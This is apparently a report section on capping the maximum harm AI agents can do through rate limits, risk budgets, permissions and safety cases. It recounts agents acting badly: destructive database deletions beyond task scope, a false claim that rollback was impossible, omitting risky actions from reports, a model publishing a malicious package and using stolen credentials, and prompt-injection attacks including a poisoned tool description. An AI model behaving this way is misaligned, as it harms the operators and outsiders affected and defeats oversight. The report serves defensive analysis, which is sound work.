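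Du and colleagues repeated the rate-limit test on 18 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, counting only unsafe actions that succeeded. Two of the 18 runs (11.1%) were unsafe without any added defence, and none were with RATION. The difference could easily be chance, and zero unsafe runs out of 18 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 15%. One of the other defences they tested had four unsafe runs, twice as many as with no defence.

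When the web page was missing, the same model behaved unsafely in ten of 12 runs without a defence. An agent told that a page has had too many requests may think it worth waiting, whereas a missing page gives it more reason to look elsewhere. If so, the wording of a refusal could affect what the agent does next. The payment service might tell the purchasing agent that the limit is deliberate, that it should stop, and that a named member of staff will handle the order. This would be easy to try, but it relies on the model's cooperation, so it cannot lower an estimate of the maximum harm the agent could do.

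Both studies simulated a limit set by an outside website. An agent that reaches its operator's own cap may search less for alternatives, or more if it has wider access inside the company. Neither study tested this, so an operator should test the cap with the actual agent and tools before relying on it.

An agent that keeps working towards a goal after a refusal may be especially risky. In a small trial with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Jha and colleagues compared 40 normal runs with 40 in a mode that keeps the agent going until it reaches its goal. They recorded 39 instances of medium- or high-severity behaviour in the normal runs and 52 in the persistent ones. In their experiments with GPT-5, giving the model more time to think did not reduce unsafe behaviour.

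An operator could also stop any agent that takes unusually long. Errors made runs two to three times as long as normal, and runs with unsafe behaviour were longer on average than other runs with errors. But in a preliminary analysis, Jha and colleagues found that stopping agents after a certain number of steps greatly reduced how much useful work they completed. Stopping the agent would also come too late if its first response to the error was harmful.

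The company could suspend all of the purchasing agent's tools as soon as the payment service refuses a purchase, so that the agent could not then turn to e-mail or the database. This would cause more interruptions and leave more orders unfinished, so the company might suspend the tools only when the agent reaches the daily limit, and let it correct a single purchase that is a few dollars too expensive.

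Whoever reviews the case should check the tool-call records as well as the agent's summary. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, 41% of the medium- and high-severity actions that agents completed did not appear in their final reports. A purchasing agent might report that it could not buy the valves but omit that it had asked three suppliers for credit.

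## Harms that do not grow with the resources used

Caps and budgets limit how much an agent uses, but the harm it does can depend on something else. A purchasing agent can correct a quantity in an orders database with one tool call or erase every order with one call, and both count the same toward a cap on calls. Lowering the cap makes the erasure less likely but does not reduce the damage if it happens.

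### The condition a cap has to meet

Let D(n) be the most damage an agent can do with n units of a resource. A cap of n units gives a maximum-harm figure only if there is a known harm per unit, h, such that

D(n) ≤ h × n

Payments meet this condition, with h equal to one dollar of loss per dollar spent. If one permitted call can do unlimited damage, or damage that nobody can estimate, there is no value of h to use. The formula then can't give a figure for any cap above zero, even a cap of one call.

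A cap can also meet the condition and still be useless. Suppose losing the orders database would cost the company $50,000. The agent can do that damage with one command, and 43,200 commands would do no more, because it can't erase the same records twice. The value of the database sets the maximum loss, so cutting the agent's allowance to ten calls a day would not change it.

The harm per unit, h, also has to cover combinations of actions. Deleting either a database or its backup does little harm while the other is intact, but deleting both loses the data. An auditor who rated each command separately might call both minor. So h has to be the greatest extra damage one call can do after any possible sequence of earlier calls.

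Huang and Zhou recognise that individually safe actions can be dangerous together. But they also write that nested layers of containment, including rate limits and budget caps, "limit the maximum damage any single action can cause". A budget cap does limit the damage a single payment can cause, but a rate limit on calls only restricts how many other actions the agent can take in the same period.

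### One command

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, an AI coding platform, deleted a production database during a code freeze. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's own count of the lost records, which covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that he could not roll the database back. The agent was wrong, since Lemkin recovered the data manually.

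A case from April 2026 shows that an agent can do serious harm with a single call. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes a coding agent that ran into a login problem during routine work in a test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. One call deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with the live database and the backups that Railway kept in it.

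The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane complains that Railway's interface had no rate limit and no delay on destructive commands. A rate limit would not have stopped this single call, but a delay would have given him time to cancel it.

Crane wrote before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that it did. He also mentions offsite copies that Railway keeps in case of disaster, which may have saved the database. But PocketOS had no reason to expect the data to be recovered. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told a customer whose volume disappeared on April 13 that the same command deletes data immediately and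 permanently.

Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) extends this to commands sent by software. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) describes a similar feature in Amazon's cloud, where customers set the recovery period.

With a recovery period, the company can estimate the loss as the cost of restoring the data plus the cost of the interruption. But somebody has to notice the deletion before the period ends. If the purchasing agent deleted the orders database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour period would end on Sunday evening, before anyone came in on Monday. The agent must also be unable to shorten the period or empty the recycle bin.

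### Damage that continues without the agent

An agent can also start something that keeps doing damage after it stops. The harmful package that an Anthropic model published in 2026 ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. That number depended on how many systems installed the package before the registry removed it. Stopping the model straight after the upload would not have protected any of them. At the same pace for a week, the package would have reached 2,520 systems, though the pace might well have changed.

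The upload also cost no money. The model needed an e-mail address to open an account at the registry, and it first looked for a phone number so that it could sign up for one. Anthropic reports that the model tried and failed to get money for a number, then found a free e-mail provider that accepted it. A spending limit of zero would therefore not have prevented the attack.

### Access to resources outside the meter

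One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package collected credentials from the company's scanner, and the model used them to enter more of the company's infrastructure. According to Anthropic, the model did not know this company existed when it uploaded the package.

A call that reads a password counts as one call, but the password may let the agent use another organisation's servers, data and accounts. The operator's meter does not record that use unless the requests pass through it. These new channels have no cap, so in the formula for total harm their damage belongs in U, the unmetered harm.

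The PocketOS agent also relied on access that nobody had meant to give it. It found a token, a credential that lets software use an account, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses and did not know that it could also delete storage. He says Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab disagrees, citing tokens restricted to one workspace or one project, but acknowledges that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented this deletion, however many calls the agent made.

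Harm from disclosed information is hard to cap for a similar reason. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. A limit on rows or bytes might stop an agent from copying a whole customer database, but a password or the price in a secret bid takes up only a few characters. The damage depends on who reads the information and what they do with it. A company can replace a leaked password, but it has no similar remedy once a competitor has seen its price.

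### Commitments to other people

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns one incorrect answer from a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel.

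Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights. The tribunal found that the reduced fare would have been C$979.48 and awarded the difference of C$650.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, even though another page stated the policy correctly.

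The award was small because the tickets were cheap. If the chatbot had given the same answer to 1,000 customers with similar tickets, the total would have been about C$650,000, so a limit on the number of customers it served would have been a useful bound. Promises about standard, low-priced goods can nearly meet the proportionality condition, but the purchasing agent's e-mails don't, because a single message might accept a contract of any size.

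Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about what its chatbot told customers, which is a different question from whether software can sign a contract. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses apparent authority, a doctrine closer to the purchasing agent's case. A company may be bound if its own conduct leads a reasonable person to rely on its agent. If the workshop lets its agent write from a company address and pays the resulting invoices for six months, a supplier could argue that it had good reason to trust the next order.

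Sookman (2024), a lawyer, describes the ruling as an incremental step in law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. One small-claims decision does not settle how a court would treat a $30,000 order from an AI agent. But a company calculating the maximum harm its agent could do can't assume the order would have no legal force.

### Reactions by others

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. No AI agent was involved, but the incident shows how much harm one message can do through other people's reactions. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the Dow Jones share index fell from 14,697 to 14,554 and then quickly recovered. Newsday cites Reuters data showing that shares in the S&P 500 briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

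Prices recovered and the main indexes ended the day higher, so the $136.5 billion loss was temporary. But people who sold during the fall lost money, presumably to those who bought from them. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) argues that the tweet alone can't explain the drop. Other users repeated it about 4,000 times in less than a minute, and investors trusted the agency's verified account. Automated trading probably contributed too.

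*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) roughly estimates how much one false post could cost AI trading agents. In its tests, a post led an agent with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 of borrowed money to trade about $16,000 of shares. The paper estimates that such a trade costs the agent between $5 and $20 through worse prices. At about $10 each, 100,000 agents that read the same post would lose about $1 million in total. The total grows faster than the number of agents if their orders arrive within a few seconds of one another.

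Here N is the size of the audience, which a cap on the poster does not control. The paper does not use this formula to explain the 2013 fall, because it has no estimate of how many automated readers there were. According to the paper, a crash of that size would also need a market with few buyers and sellers, and no time for people to intervene.

Reactions can spread losses without any false message. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, cite research on August 2007, when forced selling by one or more large investment funds moved share prices and caused losses at many other funds that held similar shares but had no formal connection to the sellers.

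The purchasing agent could set off a smaller reaction of this kind. If it mistakenly told all eight suppliers by e-mail that the company could not pay its bills, they might all demand payment in advance for further deliveries. The loss would depend on how long the company took to reassure them.

### What a small share of irreversible actions shows

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls from software that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. The paper's example is sending an e-mail to a customer.

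This makes such actions easier to restrict. If the purchasing agent made 1,000 calls a day and the average share of them were such actions, a person would need to review only eight, and the other 992 could go ahead without delay.

But the 0.8% does not measure damage, because one of those 8,000 calls might do more harm than all the others together. Anthropic warns that a single error can have significant consequences. The sample also comes mostly from ordinary use, whereas a hijacked agent could make only irreversible calls.

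The share of irreversible actions may be much higher for a particular agent, such as one that writes to suppliers. Software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls in the sample, and a programming agent that edits the same file fifty times adds fifty reversible calls. Even at the average share, an agent making 43,200 calls a day would take about 346 irreversible actions each day.

Anthropic's model Claude classified each call without seeing the whole sequence of actions, so it could miss an agent that deletes a backup in one call and the database in another. Some of the facts needed to classify a call may not appear in the agent's records at all. For example, until Railway changed its system, a customer could undo a deletion made through the website but not the same deletion made by software, which could not be known from the deletion command alone.

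### Fewer actions, fewer accidents

Caps can still make a disaster less likely, because an agent that takes fewer actions has fewer chances to cause one. The formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of at least one disaster in n actions, where p is now the chance that a single action causes one. If p is 0.1%, the chance of disaster is 63% over 1,000 actions and 4.9% over 50.

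| Actions | Chance of disaster if p is 0.1% | Chance of disaster if p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 43,200 | over 99.9% | 98.7% |

Even when a single call could be ruinous, there is a strong reason to cap an agent's calls, because fewer calls mean fewer chances of disaster. A low cap also makes the agent easier to test. To keep the chance of disaster below 1% a day at 43,200 calls a day, the chance per call has to be below about one in 4.3 million, and a tester would need about 13 million calls without a disaster to show this with 95% confidence. At 50 calls a day, about 15,000 test calls would be enough.

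The cap has to reduce the total number of actions, though. If the workshop needs 1,000 actions and the agent takes 50 a day, the job lasts 20 days and the chance of disaster over the whole job is still 63%. A daily cap mainly helps by stopping pointless actions, such as endless retries, or by giving somebody time to find and correct a fault.

The cap also doesn't change how severe a disaster would be. Suppose a disaster would cost the company $500,000. If the agent stops after the first disaster, cutting the number of actions from 1,000 to 50 reduces the expected loss from about $316,000 to $24,000, but the maximum loss is still $500,000.

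The formula also assumes that each action carries the same independent risk, but an agent may misunderstand the task from the start. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that only the test environment would be affected. Such explanations are not always reliable, but the mistake is plausible. If an agent begins one task in a hundred with a false belief like this and acts on it immediately, the chance of disaster is at least 1% per task, whether the cap is 50 actions or five. The risk may rise when the agent reaches its cap, since Jha and colleagues found that ordinary errors could provoke unsafe behaviour.

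The argument fails completely when the agent or an attacker chooses the harmful action first. Someone who hides an instruction on a supplier's web page can ask for the deletion immediately, without 49 harmless actions before it. A low cap can still hinder an attack that needs many steps, such as a long search for a password. But the purchasing agent already has access to the orders database, so it can do the damage with its first call.

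### The purchasing agent's e-mails and database

For these two permissions, the company should first decide which kinds of action to allow. A numerical limit becomes useful once each permitted action can do only a known amount of damage.

| Action | What the company should do | Damage still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a supplier for a price | Use a fixed form and a list of eight addresses | Wasted time, limited by a daily number of messages |
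| Write any other e-mail | Require a member of staff to approve it | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |
| Accept a contract or buy on credit | Remove the permission | Claims by a supplier who was not told |
| Add or correct an order | Limit the order's value and keep a history | The value limit times the number of orders |
| Delete records or change them in bulk | Remove the permission and keep backups | Restoration costs and recent entries |

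With the fixed form, the agent chooses only a part number and a quantity, and an ordinary program writes the message. The agent can't use the form to accept a contract or start a rumour about unpaid bills. The form should also state that the workshop owes nothing until it has approved a purchase. A notice on the workshop's website would be weaker protection, since Air Canada's website had a page that stated its policy correctly and this did not help the airline. The tribunal also rejected Air Canada's appeal to its contract terms because the airline had not produced them, so the workshop should have its suppliers sign the restriction and should keep a copy.

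A person can review the messages that don't fit a form. Huang and Zhou recommend blocking dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically, and sending only the rest to a human. They warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking. If price enquiries go out automatically, the workshop's reviewer may have only a few messages a day to read.

The company can let the agent add and correct single orders in the orders database, but not delete them or change its own permissions. The database itself has to enforce these limits. Even then, the agent could set every quantity to zero, one order at a time. At 30 calls a minute, it could ruin 3,000 orders in 100 minutes, so the company still needs backups.

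If the company copies the database every hour to an account the agent can't reach, a sudden erasure destroys at most about an hour's entries, though the company still has to restore the rest and its work is interrupted. This assumes that the company has tested the restoration and notices the damage while a good copy still exists. If it keeps copies for 30 days and the agent has been changing quantities for 31 days, every copy contains errors.

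The remedies listed after the two database deletions mostly restricted what an agent could do or made deletions easier to reverse, and none set a lower limit on the number of calls an agent could make. According to Fortune, Replit separated its customers' test databases from their live ones, improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Railway added a delay before deletions, including deletions of backups, and promised to make it clearer what each access token allows.

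Once the kinds of action are fixed, a numerical cap can again limit the possible loss to a known amount. Suppose the database refuses any order worth more than $200 unless a clerk approves it, and checks the value against a price list the agent can't edit. Each call can then create at most $200 of unwanted orders for the company to pay by invoice. At 43,200 calls a day, that would still allow $8.64 million of unwanted orders. If the company also limits the agent to 20 new or changed orders a day, the maximum falls to $4,000. Together with the $1,000 the agent can pay out itself, this could cost the company up to $5,000 a day.

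## Budgets that count risk instead of resources

A cap on tool calls treats a corrected order and an erased orders database as equal. One proposed repair is to give every action a weight that reflects the damage it could do, and to have the meter add up weights instead of calls. Write w(a) for the weight of an action a, and W for the budget. The meter refuses any action that would break the rule

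w(a₁) + w(a₂) + … + w(aₙ) ≤ W

Suppose the weights are in dollars, and each is at least as large as the most its action could cost, whatever the agent has done before. All the actions together can then cost at most W. For example, the purchasing agent might have a risk budget of $1,000 a day, with a weight of $1 for a price enquiry and $200 for a new order. It could send 1,000 enquiries, place five orders or do some of each, and the day's actions could cost at most $1,000.

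### Origins in access control and AI safety

The idea is older than AI agents. Du and colleagues, who built the RATION system, trace it to a 2004 report by JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. Conventional access control checks whether a person has the right role or permission to open a file. JASON proposed making an acceptable level of risk an explicit part of the decision. Du and colleagues favour a system that estimates the risk of each access, keeps a running total and compares it with a threshold for the task or the person.

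Later researchers worked mainly on estimating the risk of a single access, and few organisations adopted the approach. Du and colleagues suggest that ordinary permissions worked well enough for people, who mostly act in good faith, fear being caught and can do only a limited amount in a day. An agent works at machine speed and has no punishment to fear, so a running total of risk is more useful.

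AI safety researchers developed a related idea, the impact penalty. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalising an AI for how much the world differs from one in which it was never switched on. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing, and penalises the agent for any change in how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Breaking a vase is penalised because the agent can no longer achieve any goal that needs the vase. This avoids the main difficulty of a risk budget, because nobody has to assign a weight to each action. But the penalty is part of the agent's own objective, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. It also gives no guarantee if the model ends up pursuing some other objective, whereas a meter outside the model does not depend on the model's objective.

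### How one wrong weight breaks the total

Suppose the purchasing agent also has a command that archives old orders. The company gives this command a weight of $5, because the usual mistake is to archive an order somebody still needs, and a clerk can restore it in a few minutes. But the command accepts a range of dates, and one covering every year would remove the whole database, at a cost of $50,000.

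| Action | Weight | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Price enquiry | $1 | $1 |
| New order | $200 | $200 |
| Archive command | $5 | $50,000 |

The agent can delete the database, which the budget counts as $5, and use the remaining $995 on four bad orders and 195 pointless enquiries. The day costs the company $50,995, but the meter shows $1,000. Two of the three weights are correct, and adding 200 more correct weights would not change the result.

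If L(a) is the true worst loss from an action, the budget guarantees only that

total loss ≤ W × the largest value of L(a) / w(a)

For the archive command, L(a) / w(a) is 10,000, so the guaranteed maximum is $10 million. The real maximum is lower only because the agent can't destroy the same database twice. The action whose weight most understates its potential harm sets the bound, and an attacker who knows the weights will look for that action.

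A smaller budget doesn't solve this, because the agent can still run the archive command unless the budget is below $5. Multiplying every weight by ten as a safety margin doesn't solve it either. The archive command would then count as $50 and still fit within the budget, but a new order would count as $2,000, so the agent could never place one.

With the correct weight of $50,000, the meter would always block the command, just as removing the permission would. A risk budget therefore improves on ordinary permissions only for actions whose worst loss is well below the budget. An action with no finite worst loss can't have a weight, so the company has to remove it or require a person's approval.

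The $5 could be an expected loss, which is how *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) measures an action's risk. If the archive command erased the database once in 10,000 uses, its expected loss would be $5. But someone who has hijacked the agent will choose the destructive date range on purpose, so the 1-in-10,000 rate would no longer apply.

*Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) measures an action's risk by the largest loss it could cause, across every state the outside system might be in and every result the action might have. This measure is better suited to setting a maximum. An action counts as consequential if its largest loss reaches a threshold. The calculation still relies on someone's description of what each action can do, which may leave out a detail such as the date range. The paper states that loss thresholds "do not themselves prove safety". Similarly, *A Policy Algebra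 for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that its gate admits only actions below a risk ceiling, but the proof takes the operator's risk function as given.

Some scales only rank actions, so their scores aren't suitable for adding. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades actions by whether anyone can reverse them, whether they affect other people and whether they give someone new access. Its highest level, six, is for a chain of increasingly severe actions, such as copying data out and then deleting it. These grades are useful for comparing attacks, but two actions at level three need not do as much damage as one chain at level six, so a budget of six levels a day would have no clear meaning.

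### The theorem in *Bounded Agents*

*Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026, applies a risk budget to agents that delegate work to helpers. When a session starts, the system sets six ceilings that the agents can't change:

- the number of times work can pass from one agent to the next
- the cumulative blast radius
- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- the combination of actions across different domains
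- the cost of computing

The cumulative blast radius is the one that adds up risk weights. Each resource has a score from 0 to 1, which the paper calculates by default as

score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope here means how many people or systems are affected. In the paper's illustrative scores, a calendar entry gets 0.14, a shared document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72, an external e-mail 0.78 and a production database 0.88.

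An agent can reach a resource if its permissions include the resource and the resource's score fits within the agent's remaining blast-radius budget. The theorem is that a helper can never reach anything that the agent above it cannot.

The proof first shows that the helper can't gain a permission its parent lacks, because the system gives it only those permissions that appear both in its parent's scope and in the helper's own role. It then shows that the helper has no more budget left than its parent, because the helper's ceiling can't be higher than its parent's and everything the parent has already used counts against the helper too. Any score that fits within the helper's remaining budget therefore also fits within the parent's. The same reasoning applies to the helper's own helpers, and so on down the chain.

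Suppose a parent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2. With 0.8 left, it can send an external e-mail but can't touch the production database. By default, a helper's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, so this helper's ceiling is 0.7, and 0.2 of that already counts as used. With 0.5 left, it can edit a shared document but can't send the e-mail.

The theorem covers a single chain of agents. If the parent starts two helpers side by side, each has 0.5 left. Together with the parent's 0.2, they could use 1.2, which is more than the parent's ceiling. Preventing this requires a count shared by all the agents, or a rule like the one in *Agent Contracts*, under which the helpers' budgets can't add up to more than the parent's.

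The proof requires that the scores be the same for every agent in the chain and that the ceilings never rise, but it would still hold if the scores were picked at random. The paper's remark that the specific values "affect only the tightness of the bound" is true of a bound on scores but not of a bound on damage.

The default formula probably understates serious damage, because it gives very different losses similar scores. The production database scores only about six times as high as a calendar entry, although losing it could easily do thousands of times more damage. An agent that needs to edit seven calendar entries needs a ceiling of at least 0.98, which is also high enough to let it reach the database. The operator would have to use permissions to keep the agent away from the database.

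The budget also assigns scores to resources instead of actions, so reading one row of a database uses as much of the budget as deleting the whole database. The paper separately scores each action on irreversibility, blast radius and sensitivity, and that score determines whether a person has to approve the action.

### What the tests of *Bounded Agents* measured

In its main security test, *Bounded Agents* assumes that an attacker fully controls the model. The test software inserts the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, using 609 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for hijacked agents. The defence cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from 75–100%, depending on the area of work, to zero. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as changing a scheduled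 payment.

These results are strong, but they are not evidence for risk budgets, because the cumulative budget is not among the checks that the paper lists as blocking each kind of attack. Most of the protection came from banning certain combinations of actions, such as reading a document and then sending an external message, and from checking that each action suited the declared task. The budget check did stop one of the paper's own attacks, in which an agent attempted three transfers with a limit of two. That shows the software can enforce a count, but it doesn't test whether the scores reflect real damage.

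On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attempts to cause direct harm succeeded. Those attacks needed only one action of a permitted type, so there was no forbidden combination to detect. Accurate weights would be most useful against attacks like these. The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. With one pair missing from the list, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded.

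An attacker could also read the data in one session and send it in another, because the record of earlier actions covers only one session. The six ceilings also cover only one session.

Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, the defence reduced the share of user tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points when it refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could give approval. Under the stricter setting, completion fell most on banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%. These losses come from all the checks together, so they don't show how much a risk budget alone would reduce completion.

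### RATION's separate limits

RATION, which Du and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids the problem of adding unlike risks by keeping a separate count for each quantity and comparing each count with its own limit.

Some limits come from the user. Before a task begins, a language model turns any restrictions in the user's request into rules. Ordinary code then checks each tool call and blocks any that breaks a rule. For example, if a manager tells the purchasing agent to place at most three orders with one named supplier, each for no more than $150, the agent could spend at most $450.

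These are hard limits, but they depend on the language model interpreting the request correctly. If the manager states no limits, RATION sets none. If the model produces rules in an invalid form, it gets one more try, and after a second failure the task runs without them. An operator who needs a maximum-harm figure would have to change this so that the task stops instead.

RATION bases its other limits on earlier runs of similar tasks. It allows only the tools that those runs used, and it sets thresholds for total tool calls, calls that change data or contact someone outside, and tokens. Each threshold is normally the 95th percentile of the earlier runs, so about one ordinary run in twenty would exceed it. With fewer than 20 earlier runs, the threshold is the highest value among them.

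RATION blocks any tool that isn't on the list, but each of its thresholds rises by half whenever it interrupts the agent, so the thresholds are not hard bounds.

To measure what each group of limits contributed, Du and colleagues added the groups one at a time. They tested agents on the telecom tasks of the DTap benchmark and on a second benchmark, AgentDyn. Both benchmarks include outside material containing hostile text meant to hijack the agent.

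| Limits in force | Attacks that succeeded, DTap telecom | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| User's limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also the user's limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also the behavioural thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The limits on single actions produced most of the improvement in both cases. They include restrictions on values, such as who may receive an e-mail, so numerical limits alone don't account for the improvement. The limits on totals helped much more on AgentDyn than on the telecom tasks.

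The behavioural thresholds made no difference to attack success on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. Du and colleagues added the thresholds last, when few successful attacks were left, so the experiment may understate how well the thresholds could work alone.

Telecom was also one of RATION's better areas. Across all 14 areas of DTap, it reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%, but on medical tasks only from 48.5% to 39.4%. Even the 1.4% on AgentDyn only measures how often attacks succeeded. It doesn't limit the damage a successful attack could do, because RATION counts calls without weighing the potential harm of each.

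Du and colleagues also let attackers adapt to the defence. In two of these tests, attack software with information about how RATION worked could make up to 200 attempts per telecom task and revise its hostile text after each one. The attack success rate rose from 6.4% to 12.0% in one test and 15.7% in the other.

All of these successes relied on changing the descriptions that tell the agent how to use its tools. In one case, the attacker added a false rule to a billing tool's description, telling the agent to round bills up to the next $10. The agent looked up the right customer, found a bill of $75.89 and told the user it was $80. Every tool call was legitimate, so no limit on calls would have prevented the false answer. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run, the success rate of both attacks fell to 1.2%.

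### Limits on one action and on the total

Aldridge and Krawciw propose using two ceilings together for agents that deal with a financial firm's customers. Let v(a) be the size of an action's consequence, such as the amount of a refund. The agent may act alone only if

v(a) ≤ κ

where κ is the ceiling for a single action. The values of v(a) over a rolling period must also add up to no more than a second ceiling, K. An action above κ goes to a person for approval, and if the total exceeds K, the agent can't act alone until somebody has reviewed the case. Aldridge and Krawciw want people outside the team that builds the agent to set both numbers, with lower ceilings for agents that act more independently.

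Suppose κ is $50 per refund and K is $1,000 a day. With both ceilings, the agent needs at least 20 refunds to reach $1,000. Without the $50 ceiling, it could lose the full $1,000 on one bad refund before anyone had a chance to notice, and without the daily ceiling, it could make any number of $50 refunds.

These figures cover only what the agent does alone, because a person can approve a larger refund. A firm with several agents also needs a ceiling for the whole group. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that agents built on the same vendor's model may all start making the same mistake after an update.

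For actions that don't involve money, such as suspending an account, Aldridge and Krawciw would have each institution assign scores on its own severity scale. Both ceilings then depend on those scores. The purchasing agent's archive command, weighted at $5, would stay under ceilings of $50 per action and $1,000 per day, but could still remove the whole database.

The company can fix this by changing the command so its weight is easier to establish. Suppose the database limits each call to archiving ten orders, and replacing a lost order costs at most $20. One call can then do at most $200 of damage. With a weight of $200 and a daily budget of $1,000, the agent can use the command five times a day and lose at most 50 orders.

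## Defending a maximum-harm figure in a safety case

With its e-mails and orders restricted, the purchasing agent is simple enough for the company to write out the whole argument. Suppose the payment limit is $1,000 per calendar day, and the agent's access to every tool expires after 72 hours unless a member of staff checks its recent work and renews it. The company can then make this claim:

*Between one renewal and the next, the agent's payments, orders, price enquiries and model use cannot cost the company more than $20,280.*

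The claim covers one agent, the tools and limits in the table, and the company's own money. It does not rely on any assumption about how the model behaves. The limit of 50 enquiries a day and the cost of $1 per enquiry are invented.

| Harm channel | Sub-claim | Most it can cost in 72 hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | The payment service allows $1,000 per date, and 72 hours can touch four dates | $4,000 | Refused test payments, including several sent at once |
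| New or changed orders | The database allows 20 a day, worth up to $200 each | $16,000 | Refused test orders, and a price list the agent can't edit |
| Price enquiries | The mail program sends 50 a day, each wasting up to $1 of staff time | $200 | The code of the fixed form, and a refused 51st message |
| Model use | The gateway allows $20 a day and reserves the cost of each call | $80 | Gateway records that match the provider's bill |
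| Deletions and bulk changes | The agent's account can't make them | $0 | A refused deletion using the agent's own password |

The company also has to list the harms for which it has no figure:

- an e-mail that commits the company to something the reviewer overlooked
- a changed order that leaves a machine idle for lack of a part
- information that leaks through an approved e-mail, or through the web addresses the agent requests
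- losses to suppliers, competitors and other outsiders
- anything the agent does by a route nobody has listed

These harms make up U in the formula for total harm. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, uses the term "residual risk" for the risk left after all controls. IMDA warns that some residual risk will always remain and asks organisations to decide whether they can tolerate it.

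The $20,280 figure also depends on five conditions: the limits work, the agent has no other passwords, its access expires, the values per unit are right, and nobody raises a limit. If the company is 99% sure of each condition, and its doubts are independent, it is only about 95% sure that all five hold. A safety case should therefore list the conditions next to the figure.

### The difference between payments and harm

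The claim "Direct payments cannot exceed $4,000 before shutdown" depends only on the payment service and the time limit on access. An auditor can check it by trying to exceed the limit.

The claim "The agent cannot cause more than $4,000 of harm" covers every way the agent could cause harm, and it is false for this agent. Eighty unwanted orders could cost $16,000 even if the agent made no payments. Removing its access to orders would prevent that loss but would not prove the claim, because a reviewer might still approve an e-mail that accepts a $30,000 contract.

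A payroll agent described by IMDA shows that the two figures can differ even within one channel. The agent belongs to Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. The human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer before each monthly run, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Suppose the salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is $25,000. The ceiling guarantees that no more than $525,000 can leave the account. If the agent could choose the payees, the company could lose the full $525,000.

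To reduce the possible loss to about $25,000, the company would also have to fix the list of payees and cap each person's pay at slightly more than their salary. Terminal 3 keeps bank details and salaries in secure hardware that the agent can't read, and the hardware blocks any action outside the limits the director has signed.

### How other fields state a maximum

Property insurers estimate more than one maximum loss for the same building. Definitions vary between companies, but the probable maximum loss usually assumes that protection works normally, so the sprinklers come on and the fire brigade arrives. The maximum foreseeable loss assumes that active protection fails. In the insurer FM's version, only barriers such as empty space and specially built fire walls limit the fire, and these walls must stay standing even if the building on one side collapses.

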